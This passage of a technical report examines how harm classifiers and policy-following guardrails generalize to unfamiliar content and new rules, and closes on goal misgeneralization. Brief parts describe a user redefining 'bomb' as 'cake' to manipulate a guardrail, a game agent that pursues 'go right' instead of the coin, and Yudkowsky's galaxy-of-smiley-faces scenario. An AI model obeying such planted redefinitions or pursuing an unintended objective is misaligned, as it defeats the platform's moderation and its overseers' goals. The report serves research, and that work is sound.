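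The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these failures. On LIVING-17, a ResNet-50 lost 32 points of accuracy on new kinds, but its average confidence fell by only 9 points. Su and colleagues also tried to detect images of new kinds by their low confidence. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, they caught only 12% to 16% of the new ones on the three larger test sets. Confidence fell much more when familiar images were blurred or otherwise degraded enough to cause the same loss of accuracy. If harm classifiers behave like this, a platform that sends uncertain cases to human moderators cannot count on unfamiliar threats being among them. Su and colleagues studied only images and leave open whether language models are similarly overconfident.

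### Why the training data do not settle the answer

BREEDS never changes a correct label, so its shift is a covariate shift. It is an extreme one, because the test inputs come from a region where P(X) was zero during training.

Suppose two rules, f and g, give the same label to every input that can occur in training:

f(x) = g(x) wherever P_train(x) > 0.

Any model then has the same training error under f as under g, however many examples the developer collects. "Dog" and "poodle or terrier" are two such rules if the training dogs are all poodles and terriers. The labels fit both rules equally well, so something else, such as the model's architecture or starting parameters, must lead the model to one or the other.

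Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. A toy harm classifier shows how it works. Let x have one entry per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and let y be 1 for messages to block and −1 for the rest. The loss on one message is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), where w holds the weights. Its slope with respect to the weight of word j is

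−y x_j σ(−y w·x).

If "gate" never occurs in the training messages, x_j is 0 in all of them and so is the slope. Training never moves the weight for "gate", which keeps whatever value it had at the start. In general, the final weights are

ŵ = w*_ref + (the part of w_init perpendicular to all the training inputs).

The training data determine the first term, w*_ref, and therefore the model's output on any input that is a combination of training inputs. The starting weights, w_init, determine how the model treats everything else. Deep networks are more complicated because many inputs share the same parameters, but their starting weights can also affect their behavior outside the training data.

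BREEDS measures whether a model extends a label in the way people do. The intended category includes Dalmatians, so a model that rejects them has learned an objective that differs from the intended category. This is true even though its training labels were all correct and, if the data permitted either rule, it made no mistake about the data. The tester can conclude this without knowing what the model learned instead, which might be "poodle or terrier" or something that involves grass in the background.

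"No support" is a matter of degree in practice. No two photographs are identical, and a timber wolf may look more like a coyote from the training set than two coyotes in that set look like each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count an input as out of support if it could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. They sort real images this way using estimates from a second classifier, trained to tell the two datasets apart.

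### Benchmarks that only change the mix of known groups

In many tests of subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also appears in training. Waterbirds, a common one, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but all four combinations occur, and testers measure accuracy on the rare ones. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks based on real data, includes a similar test closer to content moderation, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as toxicity classification across demographic identities. Comments that mention each group appear in both training and testing, and the concern is whether the classifier treats some groups worse than others. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) borrows the BREEDS method of grouping ImageNet classes but uses it to vary the mix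 of known groups.

*Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes four types of subpopulation shift: a misleading correlation that holds only in the training data, an imbalance among attributes, an imbalance among labels, and "attribute generalization", in which an attribute is missing from the training data. BREEDS tests the last type.

The difference affects whether reweighting the training data could fix an error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 90% of cats are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors. A model that uses only the setting is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time if the pattern reverses. The training data included correctly labeled outdoor cats and indoor dogs that the model got wrong, so giving those examples more weight could fix the problem. A model trained only on poodles and terriers has no Dalmatians in its training data to reweight.

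A WILDS-style test could show that a harm classifier blocks harmless comments because they mention a religion. A classifier could pass that test and still miss a form of threat that first appeared after the developer collected the training data.

### Pretrained models and whether they have already met the new kinds

If a model's starting parameters determine how it behaves outside its training data, pretraining it on a large, general dataset before training it on the task should matter a great deal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models on ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs that closely resembles ImageNet. They compared each model's accuracy with that expected of a model trained from scratch with the same ImageNet accuracy, and the largest gain was 1.8 points. On sketches of the same objects, which look unlike anything in ImageNet, some pretrained models gained substantially.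 Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate but does not correct biases in its training data.

Recognizing new kinds of bear requires extrapolation, and pretrained models do much better on them. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) tested several pretrained models on LIVING-17. They adapted each model in two ways: fine-tuning, which updates all its parameters, and linear probing, which trains only a new final layer.

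| Starting point on LIVING-17 | Adaptation | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random parameters (2020) | Full training | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images | Fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images | Linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on web images with text (CLIP) | Fine-tuning | 94.7% | 67.3% |
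| ResNet-50, pretrained on web images with text (CLIP) | Linear probing | 94.7% | 78.6% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on web images with text (CLIP) | Fine-tuning | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on web images with text (CLIP) | Linear probing | 97.5% | 87.6% |

The best result reduced the drop in accuracy from 34 points to 10. The gains were smaller on ENTITY-30, where a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images reached 63.2% on new kinds with linear probing, 27 points below its accuracy on familiar ones.

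Fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on new kinds in every pair, although it matched or exceeded linear probing on familiar kinds. Kumar and colleagues explain this with the same fact about slopes that left the weight for "gate" unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model's features for inputs that resemble the training data but leaves them unchanged in other directions. The final layer is fitted to the changed features, so it makes errors on the unchanged ones. Training the final layer first and fine-tuning afterwards avoided most of this loss, and the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet images reached 82.6% accuracy on new kinds. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on a platform's past moderation decisions could have the same problem, because accuracy on familiar kinds of abuse can rise while the model gets worse at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

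The models pretrained on ImageNet images had already been trained on unlabeled pictures of all the new kinds, including polar bears and brown bears. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the web, may have had even more help. In LIVING-17, the names of 22 of the 34 held-out kinds contain the name of their category, as in "kit fox" and "howler monkey", so ordinary captions could have taught it which animals belong together.

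Su and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because the held-out kinds in their 25 categories come from a larger version of ImageNet and lie outside the 1,000 classes used for pretraining. Pretraining hardly reduced the extra errors that the new kinds caused. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch lost 30.3 points on them, and a pretrained one lost 28.0. Pretraining did make new kinds easier to detect. A novelty score based on the network's features ranked a random new image above a random familiar one 75% of the time with pretraining and 45% without it, where 50% is chance. The small reduction in errors suggests that much of the improvement on LIVING-17 came from prior exposure. This evidence is indirect, because the categories are different and pretraining on 1,000 ImageNet classes gives a model far less breadth than CLIP's training on web data.

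Whether earlier exposure to the new members spoils the test depends on the test's purpose. If a developer wants to know what a model learned from its labels, exposure spoils the test, because the model may have learned the category before it received them. If a platform only wants to know whether its classifier will catch an unfamiliar threat, the source of the ability does not matter. If a model has seen thousands of polar bears and still does not group them with black bears, its failure is also harder to excuse, since polar bears were not new to it.

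The benchmark is still in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) includes all four of its tasks, with separate test sets for familiar and new kinds. But for most current models, a developer would have to check the pretraining data before calling any kind new.

### Categories that do not look alike

BREEDS works because its designers removed the categories on which it would fail, such as "covering", whose members share a use but not an appearance. The annotators' results support that decision. When Santurkar and colleagues repeated the study with categories from the unedited WordNet, annotators were less accurate, even on kinds they had just seen. One such category, "covering", includes window shades, pajamas and football helmets. A person shown those examples without the word would probably struggle to tell what they have in common.

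Many categories of harm are more like "covering" than like "dog". The message "the blue door, the broken gate" belongs with "I'll kill you" because of what the sender means by it and because the recipient lives behind that door, even though it reads like a note to a delivery driver. A person who had seen only explicit threats, and had not been given the name "threat" for them, might well classify the message as harmless. A classifier that does the same has failed to track the intended category, but it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from its examples.

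BREEDS itself provides some evidence on this point. LIVING-17 and NON-LIVING-26 have the same number of kinds per category, but LIVING-17 contains animals and NON-LIVING-26 contains man-made objects, which people often group by use. Its timepiece category, for example, includes stopwatches in training and parking meters in the test. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 46 points on the man-made objects and 34 on the animals. In the 2026 experiments, four of the five architectures also lost more on the man-made objects, while the fifth lost less. These results fit the idea that categories based on use are harder to extend. However, choosing among 26 categories is also harder than choosing among 17, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies across tasks.

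Even after the repairs, some labels are debatable. ENTITY-30 counts a knee pad as footwear, and if a model classifies it differently, the hierarchy may be at fault. Such cases hardly affect the overall score, since knee pads are one of 120 test kinds and could lower a model's score by at most 0.8 points. They are much more common in content moderation. Moderators may all agree that the rule against threats has not changed and still disagree about whether it covers a picture of someone's front door. The test needs a correct answer for each new kind, and when a category is defined by its purpose, someone has to consult the rule to determine that answer.

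## The view that a written definition sets the category

Some developers have the model consult a written standard, such as a content policy or a criterion. In their view, nobody can say whether a picture of a front door is a threat, or whether a long answer is better than a short one, until someone states the standard. The standard is therefore part of the question, and a tester should check whether the model applies the one it receives.

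Social scientists who classify political texts already work this way, using codebooks that define each label and tell human coders how to apply it. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives "protest" as an example. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. The same rally can therefore be a protest under one codebook and not under the other, without either codebook being wrong.

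### The definition as an input

An ordinary classifier computes f(x), where x is the content. The new kind computes f(x, d), where d is the text of the definition. After the platform permits insults to public figures, a correct model gives

f(insult to a senator, old rule) = block
f(insult to a senator, new rule) = allow.

The two inputs differ, so the limit of 2 − s on the sum of the two accuracies no longer applies, and the platform does not have to retrain. The redrawn boundary is a new value of d, so the redraw is a covariate shift. A reward model can take the same form if it receives the criterion together with the two responses.

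Developers can then measure generalization to new definitions by training on some and testing on others, much as BREEDS does with kinds of animal. The same difficulty arises if every training example carries the same definition, because a function that ignores d then fits the data as well as one that uses it. Developers therefore have to vary the definition during training in ways that change the correct answer.

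*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, applies this view in full. The model must enforce any rule the operator adds, and it may label content safe if no active rule covers it, however harmful most people would find it.

### How CoPE learns from contradictory labels

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to decide whether a text violates a content policy given as input. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and the correct label under that policy. Their method, contradictory example training, presents the same texts under policies that require different labels.

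The researchers wrote a moderate "seed" policy for each of seven areas of harm, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. They then made four strictness variants of each, from highly permissive to extremely strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. These variants also differ in wording. For some areas they also made definitional variants, in which they deleted a single element, such as one protected group in a hate speech policy, and left the rest unchanged. In those areas, each seed policy became about 15 to 25 policies.

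Suppose five policies apply to an insult and two of them forbid it. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer all five times and is right at most three times. In general, if *k* of *n* policies forbid an item, the best such classifier is right in a share

max(k, n − k)/n

of cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that contradictory labels make it impossible to succeed through memorized patterns or cultural assumptions. That holds only for disputed items. If all five policies forbid death threats and allow recipes, a classifier can get those right without reading anything. With a fifth of the items disputed two to three, it would still reach 92% overall.

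A model could also do well on the strictness variants by judging how strict a policy sounds and how extreme a text is, without matching the text to any clause. This shortcut is less useful on the definitional variants, because when a policy stops protecting one group, only messages about that group change labels, and the policy sounds almost as strict as before.

The method needs policies that give a clear answer for each text, since a vague policy would let the model fall back on general ideas of offensiveness. To find vague passages, the researchers used a procedure they call binocular labeling:

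1. They wrote a policy and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning.
2. An automated labeling tool based on GPT-4 labeled the same texts under both versions.
3. People reviewed only the texts that received different labels, and the researchers revised the policy to remove the ambiguity.
4. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

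F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). If the tool flags 100 texts under each version of the policy and 90 are the same, F1 is 0.9 and the 20 texts flagged under only one version go to the reviewers. Although Chakrabarti and colleagues also describe the threshold as agreement among humans, this procedure compares two runs of the same tool. It shows that rewording the policy hardly affects the tool's labels. If the tool misreads both versions in the same way, the labels match and nobody reviews them.

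The final test used texts and policy variants that the model had not seen in training. The table gives F1 scores for CoPE, GPT-4o (which also received the policy) and LlamaGuard3 (a guardrail with fixed categories). The researchers left out LlamaGuard3's scores in areas outside those categories, where it did poorly.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% |
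| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | not reported |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | not reported |

CoPE matched or beat a much larger model in every row, but harassment was clearly its weakest area. Its precision on harassment was 69%, so almost a third of the texts it flagged were allowed under the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the category caused this weakness.

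The Ethos result is weak evidence about reading definitions, because LlamaGuard3 scored almost as well with its fixed categories. The other rows are better evidence, but the held-out policies resemble the training policies because both are variants of the same seeds. The held-out policies also cover only part of what platforms forbid, since the researchers deliberately left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. The method therefore doesn't cover a veiled threat such as "the blue door, the broken gate".

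### How DynaGuard and SingGuard learn from many rules

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained on many policies instead of varying a few in depth. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined and reworded these into 40,000 policies. Most of the rules don't concern harm in the usual sense. One forbids discounts, and another requires the phrase "leader in innovation" when the company comes up.

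Language models then wrote a conversation between a user and a chatbot for each policy. GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models do best that way, and a conversation failed if it broke any rule. DynaGuard has to give the overall verdict on the whole policy at once. In the first stage of training, the loss on about two thirds of the examples is

−log P(y | r, x),

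where r is the set of rules, x the conversation and y the correct verdict. On the remaining third, the model also learns to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and the loss covers both. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

The test set, DynaBench, has 543 examples, and none of its rules appear in the training policies. The largest DynaGuard model reached an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3. A further experiment indicates where the ability came from. Hoover and colleagues trained the same small language model, Qwen3-4B, on different data:

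| Training data | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on WildGuard, a test of ordinary harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 41.0% |
| Harm datasets | 33.3% | 79.6% |
| Varied rules | 75.4% | 68.0% |

Learning to follow rules helped the model considerably with harm, even though the training rules included no categories of harm. The model got little better at following unfamiliar rules after learning a great deal about harm. This supports the idea that applying a definition is a separate skill that a model can transfer to new definitions.

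DynaBench does not completely isolate that skill. Its designers wrote complying and violating conversations for a given policy, so the conversation changes while the policy stays the same. A model might classify some of these conversations correctly by detecting that a chatbot has done something unusual, such as granting a refund under pressure.

SingGuard's developers address this by changing the rule in training examples and keeping the content. A language model widens a rule, narrows it or adds an exemption, and the developers recompute the label. The verdict flips in some examples but not in others. SingGuard was 74% accurate on 2,000 test examples with such rules, compared with 65% for the model it was built on. A model that always kept its default verdict would score 50% if reversed and unchanged verdicts were equally common.

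### What OpenAI's 46.3% measures

OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning to reproduce human experts' judgments on policy labeling tasks. Gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing about the policy before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists a "multi-policy accuracy" of only 46.3% for the larger of the model's two versions, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on.

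These figures look poor for a decision between two answers, but they do not measure accuracy on single decisions. The model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an input as correct only if the verdict was right under every one of them. If there are *k* policies and the model judges each one correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, the score is aᵏ. With ten policies,

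0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.46,

so a model that is right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score about 46%. With five policies, the same score would require only 85.7%. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because an ambiguous message may cause errors under several policies. Without assuming independence, a score of 46.3% on ten policies could mean an average accuracy anywhere from 46.3%, if all ten verdicts are wrong in every failure, to 94.6%, if only one is.

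The strict score does have an advantage. If a message violates one of ten policies, a model that never flags anything would get nine of the ten verdicts right but score zero on that message under OpenAI's measure.

The same model's results look much more ordinary on tests with conventional scoring. Its F1 was 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

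### Names and definitions

A model may respond to the name of a category and ignore its definition. Words such as "harassment" and "riot" appear many times in its training data, so it has learned their general meaning before it is given any particular policy. Halterman and Keith call this general meaning the background concept, in contrast to the precise one that a codebook sets out. If the two mostly agree, a model can score well without using the definition.

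They tested this on news reports of political violence in Pakistan, using a codebook with 12 labels and two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. In one test they replaced the label names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1". In another they shuffled the names, so that each stood above a different category's definition. If the platform's policy were shuffled this way, the heading "Threats" might stand above the definition of slurs, and a model that follows the definitions should then label a slur "Threats". Both models did worse with the uninformative names and with the shuffled names than with the original ones.

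A third test added an exception to a category, excluding documents that discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model had to answer correctly in all four combinations of these changes, rejecting the label only when both were present. Both models did poorly. The researchers also removed parts of the codebook one after another, and in one case Mistral-7B did better with only the category names than with the definitions included.

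Individual errors fit the same explanation. Mistral-7B put a sentence supporting education funding in a welfare category, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labeled a demonstration a "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence.

Fine-tuning on human-coded examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82. That is useful to a researcher who will keep using the same codebook. But every training example contained the same definitions, so the improvement does not show that the model learned to use them.

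In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every way of pairing label names with definitions on four datasets. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random guesses. On a logic task with three labels, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairings and averaged 0.74 with the wrong ones. On a hate speech dataset, its score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

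The meaning of these drops depends on which answers count as correct. If answers are scored against the original labels, a reader who followed the definitions without error would average −0.2 over the wrong pairings in the logic task. By that measure, GPT-4 mostly kept to the usual meanings of the names. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude both that models rely heavily on the definitions and that they often default to what they had already learned.

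Models trained to follow changing rules still do worse at adjusting a familiar category than at adding a new one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail model from Alibaba that learned the content of its built-in categories in training and receives only their names. Operators can add rules or change the scope of a category in the prompt. The model's F1 was 0.91 on added rules for an online shop and 0.75 on widened or narrowed categories. For the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, the scores were 0.77 and 0.67. On the second test, the gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 95% of violations, but only 52% of the items it flagged were violations. A model that flagged everything would have the same F1 if half the items were violations.

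The two tests use different content, so names may not explain the whole gap. But redrawing a boundary usually changes a category's scope, as when a platform keeps its ban on insults but exempts those aimed at public figures, and this appears to be the harder case. Developers can make names less informative, and SingGuard's training data vary the titles and order of the rules for this reason. Some examples show only the titles, however, so the model must infer each rule from its name.

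### Redefined numbers and words

Redefining a familiar constant is a cleaner test, because the stated meaning and the usual one give different answers. In a task that Xudong Shen contributed to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tests on which larger models do worse, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, and the only other option is 3. Every series of models did better than chance at its smallest size, but over half were at or below chance at their largest. Shen hypothesized that larger models become more confident in the usual meaning and less able to override it. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar pattern in code. After a program swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, large models still preferred code that used the names in the ordinary way.

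The best current models have largely overcome this. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran 1,244 of the redefinition items on recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63.0%. With the redefinition removed, both OpenAI models gave the usual answer about 98% of the time. Each item with and without its redefinition is in effect a flip pair, so these figures imply that GPT-6 Astra passes at least 97% of the pairs. Since the rest of the question is the same, it must be using the definition.

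*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports a similar effect on the probabilities a model assigns to words. Across 870 word pairs, a redefinition raised the probability of the newly correct completion from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the old one from 18% to 2%.

Models can also adopt a stated meaning too readily. In the translation experiments of *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models often used a supplied definition even when they were instructed to ignore it. They adopted the supplied meaning 75% of the time when the prompt used the word "means" and 57% of the time when it used "may mean".

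This is a risk for a guardrail, because the text it checks may contain its own definitions. A user could write that "bomb" means "cake" in this conversation. In a related test, OpenAI used user messages to try to make the models produce a phrase that their operator had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test used a chat setting, which OpenAI does not recommend for these models, so the rates may differ when the models only classify content.

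### What a written definition leaves out

Replacing π with 462 is much simpler than applying a real rule. Wu and Xiao also tested definitions from commercial contracts. One contract defines "Trademarks" as the names in an attached list, and a separate clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly concluded that the distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list, but answered correctly once it was given the definition.

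Across 1,500 such questions, supplying the definition raised the model's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 errors, left 157 uncorrected and made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model did not have. Some questions were also faulty. A language model had drafted the answers, and when two other models checked a sample of 20, both agreed with only 13. The contract results therefore understate how well the model applies a clear and complete definition, but content policies can have the same cross-references and gaps.

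When a definition is missing, a model tends to use a word's usual meaning without any sign of doubt. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and withheld the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words that kept their usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 229 wrong answers and repeated 93 of them in ten further attempts. Its stated confidence identified its errors on redefined common words no better than chance. Asking the model to write its own definition raised its accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.8%, while the original definition raised it to 96.6%.

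OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on more complex risks. This may be because the model misapplies an adequate policy, or because the labels contain decisions that the policy does not. For example, a rule that permits insults to public figures may not specify whether a shop owner becomes one when a video of an argument spreads online. Moderators have to decide, and a classifier trained on thousands of their decisions can learn how they treat such cases, while a model that has only the policy text must guess.

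If the second reason is right, the written definition states the intended category incompletely, and a model could apply it faithfully and still block the wrong messages. The platform can add the missing decisions to the policy once it notices them. Binocular labeling helps find them when two wordings of a vague rule lead to different labels. It won't reveal the shop owner problem if both wordings say "public figure" and the labeling tool makes the same guess both times.

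## The view that training data leave several categories open

Moderators' decisions can fill gaps in a written policy, but any finite set of decisions fits more than one rule. On this view, a tester should find items on which those rules disagree and see which rule the model follows. BREEDS does part of this with its unfamiliar dog breeds, but it records only whether the model was right.

### The machine trained on smiling faces

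The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in his essay *Magical Categories* (2008), a response to Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that simple machines should learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky imagines training such a machine on three pictures of smiles and eight of other things, such as frowns, cats and a boat. Much later, the machine becomes powerful enough to make smiley faces the size of molecules. Two rules fit all eleven labels but disagree about whether these faces count as smiles. A machine that follows the rule that counts them might fill the galaxy with them.

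Yudkowsky supports the example with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65536 possible images and 2^N ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining divisions, so n labels leave

2^(N − n)

divisions that fit. The choice among them depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

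In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objects to an earlier version of the example. Hibbard calls its assumptions contradictory because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, a difference that even simple neural networks can learn from training. Yudkowsky answers that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding whether both count as smiles depends on what people want from the category. For example, someone who classifies paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although it is only paint.

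Hibbard is right that trainers could teach the distinction by labeling tiny smiley faces as negative examples. But they would have to think of that case first, and a more intelligent machine would not make up for the missing label.

### Two rules for harassment

The same problem can arise with an ordinary harm classifier. Suppose it reads each message together with the conversation before it. The developer trains it on 1,000 messages, of which moderators have labeled 400 as harassment. Two rules fit every label:

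- Rule A: a message is harassment if it insults the recipient.
- Rule B: a message is harassment if the recipient has asked the sender to stop writing.

| Kind of message | Number in training | Number next month | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult after a request to stop | 400 | 350 | block | block |
| Friendly message from a welcome sender | 600 | 600 | allow | allow |
| Friendly message after a request to stop | 0 | 50 | allow | block |

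An example of the last kind is "Good morning! You looked lovely on the train today", sent to someone who has twice asked the sender to leave them alone. If the platform intends Rule B, a classifier that follows Rule A will score 95% next month even though it misses all 50 of the new messages. On a test made up only of such messages, it would score 0%, and a classifier that follows Rule B would score 100%.

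If the classifier follows one of these two rules, a single verdict on such a message shows which one. With k candidate rules, the tester needs at least log₂ k verdicts, so at least three for eight candidates, because each "block" or "allow" can at best halve the list. This calculation covers only the rules the tester has thought of. If all the unwelcome senders also wrote more than ten times a day, a classifier that blocks frequent senders would pass the test as well.

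The verdict also does not establish which rule is right. A platform that meant to forbid only insults would want Rule A, and its moderators would have given the 1,000 training messages the same labels.

### Models with equal accuracy and different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this ambiguity affects real models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To find out whether these models differ on other data, they repeated the same training with different random seeds, which control chance details such as the starting parameters. They then gave the models stress tests, with inputs chosen to reveal how a model reaches its answers.

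Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted accuracy on the pixelated ones. A typical pair of these models gave different labels to 25% of ordinary images and 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of objects in unusual positions and settings.

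The researchers found similar variation in 100 language models that scored how similar two sentences were. The models matched human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether a model rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models relied on gender much more than others, although all had the same training data.

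D'Amour and colleagues argue that if the data had favored one wrong rule, every model should have had the same defect. Variation between models suggests that the data were consistent with several rules and that each model learned one of them by chance. A platform that trained its harassment classifier twice could get one model close to Rule A and another close to Rule B, and the two would score equally on the usual accuracy check.

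More recently, *DIVERSE* showed how to find such models without retraining. Its method adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and searches for settings that preserve accuracy but change individual predictions. It found several such models for handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs.

However, repeated training does not reveal every wrong rule. All 50 image classifiers did badly on pixelated images, and the seeds explain only the differences between them. If a learning method is strongly biased toward one rule, every run may learn it, and the models' agreement may look like evidence that they are right.

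### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They observed the same behavior across several random seeds.

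The agent's success rate alone would have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

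Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. This agent still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, whereas one that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. To make the distinction precise, the researchers compared a path's probability if the agent is heading for some goal with its probability if the agent follows fixed reactions to its surroundings. On scripted paths through a grid, they calculated that the probability of goal-seeking was above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and 7% for paths that wandered after an unfamiliar start.

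*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more practical check. The researchers also tested their agents on levels where the true and mistaken goals coincide, to check that the agents still had the necessary skills. They then scored the agents' behavior by the mistaken goal, which they had never used in training. An equivalent check would test the harassment classifier on insults sent after a request to stop, then score its verdicts on friendly messages by Rule A. If the classifier does well on both, it can read long conversations but is applying the wrong rule.

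"Go right" was only one explanation of the agent's behavior, since the agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different objectives, neither of which involved the coin.

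A few informative training examples greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. A developer who adds a few friendly but unwanted messages to the training data should therefore still test the classifier on other such messages.

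In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never specified whether color or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the researchers cared about.

### Training several candidates and choosing between them

Instead of waiting to see which rule a model learns, a developer can train it to produce several. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could use the animal or the background and be right about every training image, but the two rules disagree about a cow in the desert. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

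1. Build a network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same earlier layers.
2. Train every head to give the correct labels on the training data.
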